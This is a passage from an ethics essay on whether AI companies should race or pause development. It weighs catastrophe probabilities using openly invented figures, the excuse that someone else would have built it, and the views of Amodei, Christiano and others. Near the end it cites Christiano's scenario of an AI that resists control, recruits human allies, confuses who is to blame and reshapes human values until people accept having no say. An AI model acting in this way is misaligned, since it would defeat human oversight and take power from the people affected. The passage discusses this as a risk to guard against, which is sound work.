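Someone who gives more weight to patients, or thinks that even a short pause would hand the lead to a dictatorship, may find that every option fails and so need the fallback rule. Humanity could die out under any option, even a joint pause if one country secretly cheated. The grades therefore have to reflect how likely the company knew the disaster was and what it did to prevent it.

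Racing usually gets the worst grade on this approach, because the company would have knowingly added to a risk for billions of people who had not agreed to it. But a decision-maker who is confident that the nearest rival is far more dangerous could give the worst grade to pausing alone and without conditions.

### Premises that reverse the verdict

The chance of catastrophe matters most. If it were only 0.1% in total, a pause could prevent at most about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, and a year's delay could cause more deaths than it prevented. Patients would then have a serious complaint about the delay, though the company would still have to explain why it had been so sure of the 0.1%.

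The case for pausing alone also depends on whether rivals would follow and what the pause would achieve. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the company carries on, 40% if it stops and a reckless rival overtakes it, and 32% if it pauses, nobody follows, and it resumes in time. The table shows how likely it must be that rivals follow for a pause to lower the overall risk.

| Risk if rivals follow | Pause whatever rivals do | Resume if nobody follows |
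|---|---|---|
| 15% (researchers use the time well) | 40% | 12% |
| 28% (they learn little) | 83% | 50% |

These invented figures show why Amodei keeps asking what people would do with the extra time. He thinks one or two years of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the main hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. If so, researchers might learn less from a pause than Amodei expects, unless they can use existing models to do the work. A company that pauses should therefore say in advance what it wants to learn and how it will know whether it has succeeded.

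The companies have better evidence than outsiders about some of these numbers, including how large their lead is and how well their tests perform. Under the present-evidence rule, they should be judged by that evidence even if they never publish it.

### The excuse that someone else would have built it

A company that loses control of its AI might say that a competitor would have built the same thing a few months later. That could be true, but those months might have been enough to find the fault or agree on a pause.

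The excuse that rivals would have carried on anyway also fails when every company uses it. If four companies each carry on because the other three would, each may be right about the others, but all four could prevent the outcome by stopping together. The excuse has become weaker since September, when the heads of all four leading labs said publicly that they wanted to slow down. A company that had never tested those statements by offering its rivals terms could not claim to know that they would have carried on.

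Someone else's willingness to do harm is a poor defence for doing it. If the factory owner had not put workers in the building without an alarm, another employer might have, but the workers could still blame the owner. Hansson's test of alternative causes shows only that the danger is not an objection to one company in particular, and it does not excuse that company for creating the danger.

Alexander makes the different and better argument that a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that a mutual pause is his first choice, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second. He supports the safer competitor only if both fail. This defence could succeed, but it needs evidence that the added safety of the company's AI outweighs the speed the company adds to the race. Amodei concedes that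 being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic encourages others both to adopt better practices and to race, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

### Judges who are dead or changed

In the worst branches, nobody survives to object to the decision, so the company has to rely on Hansson's imagined judge. If the chance of an AI takeover next year is 10%, a company that races will probably see no takeover, but the judge should find it just as reckless as if one had happened.

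Survivors might be poor judges too. Christiano warns that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame. People might condemn the officials who had tried to shut it down. Over time, AI systems that advise, teach and entertain almost everyone could change what people value, until most people were content to have no say in how the world is run. The company must judge by its present values, so it cannot count that contentment in its favour.

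Likewise with a pause, citizens who had grown up under a strict international AI authority might approve of its powers only because they had never known anything else. A government that values open debate and limits on power today should ask whether the authority would preserve them, even if people would eventually stop missing them.
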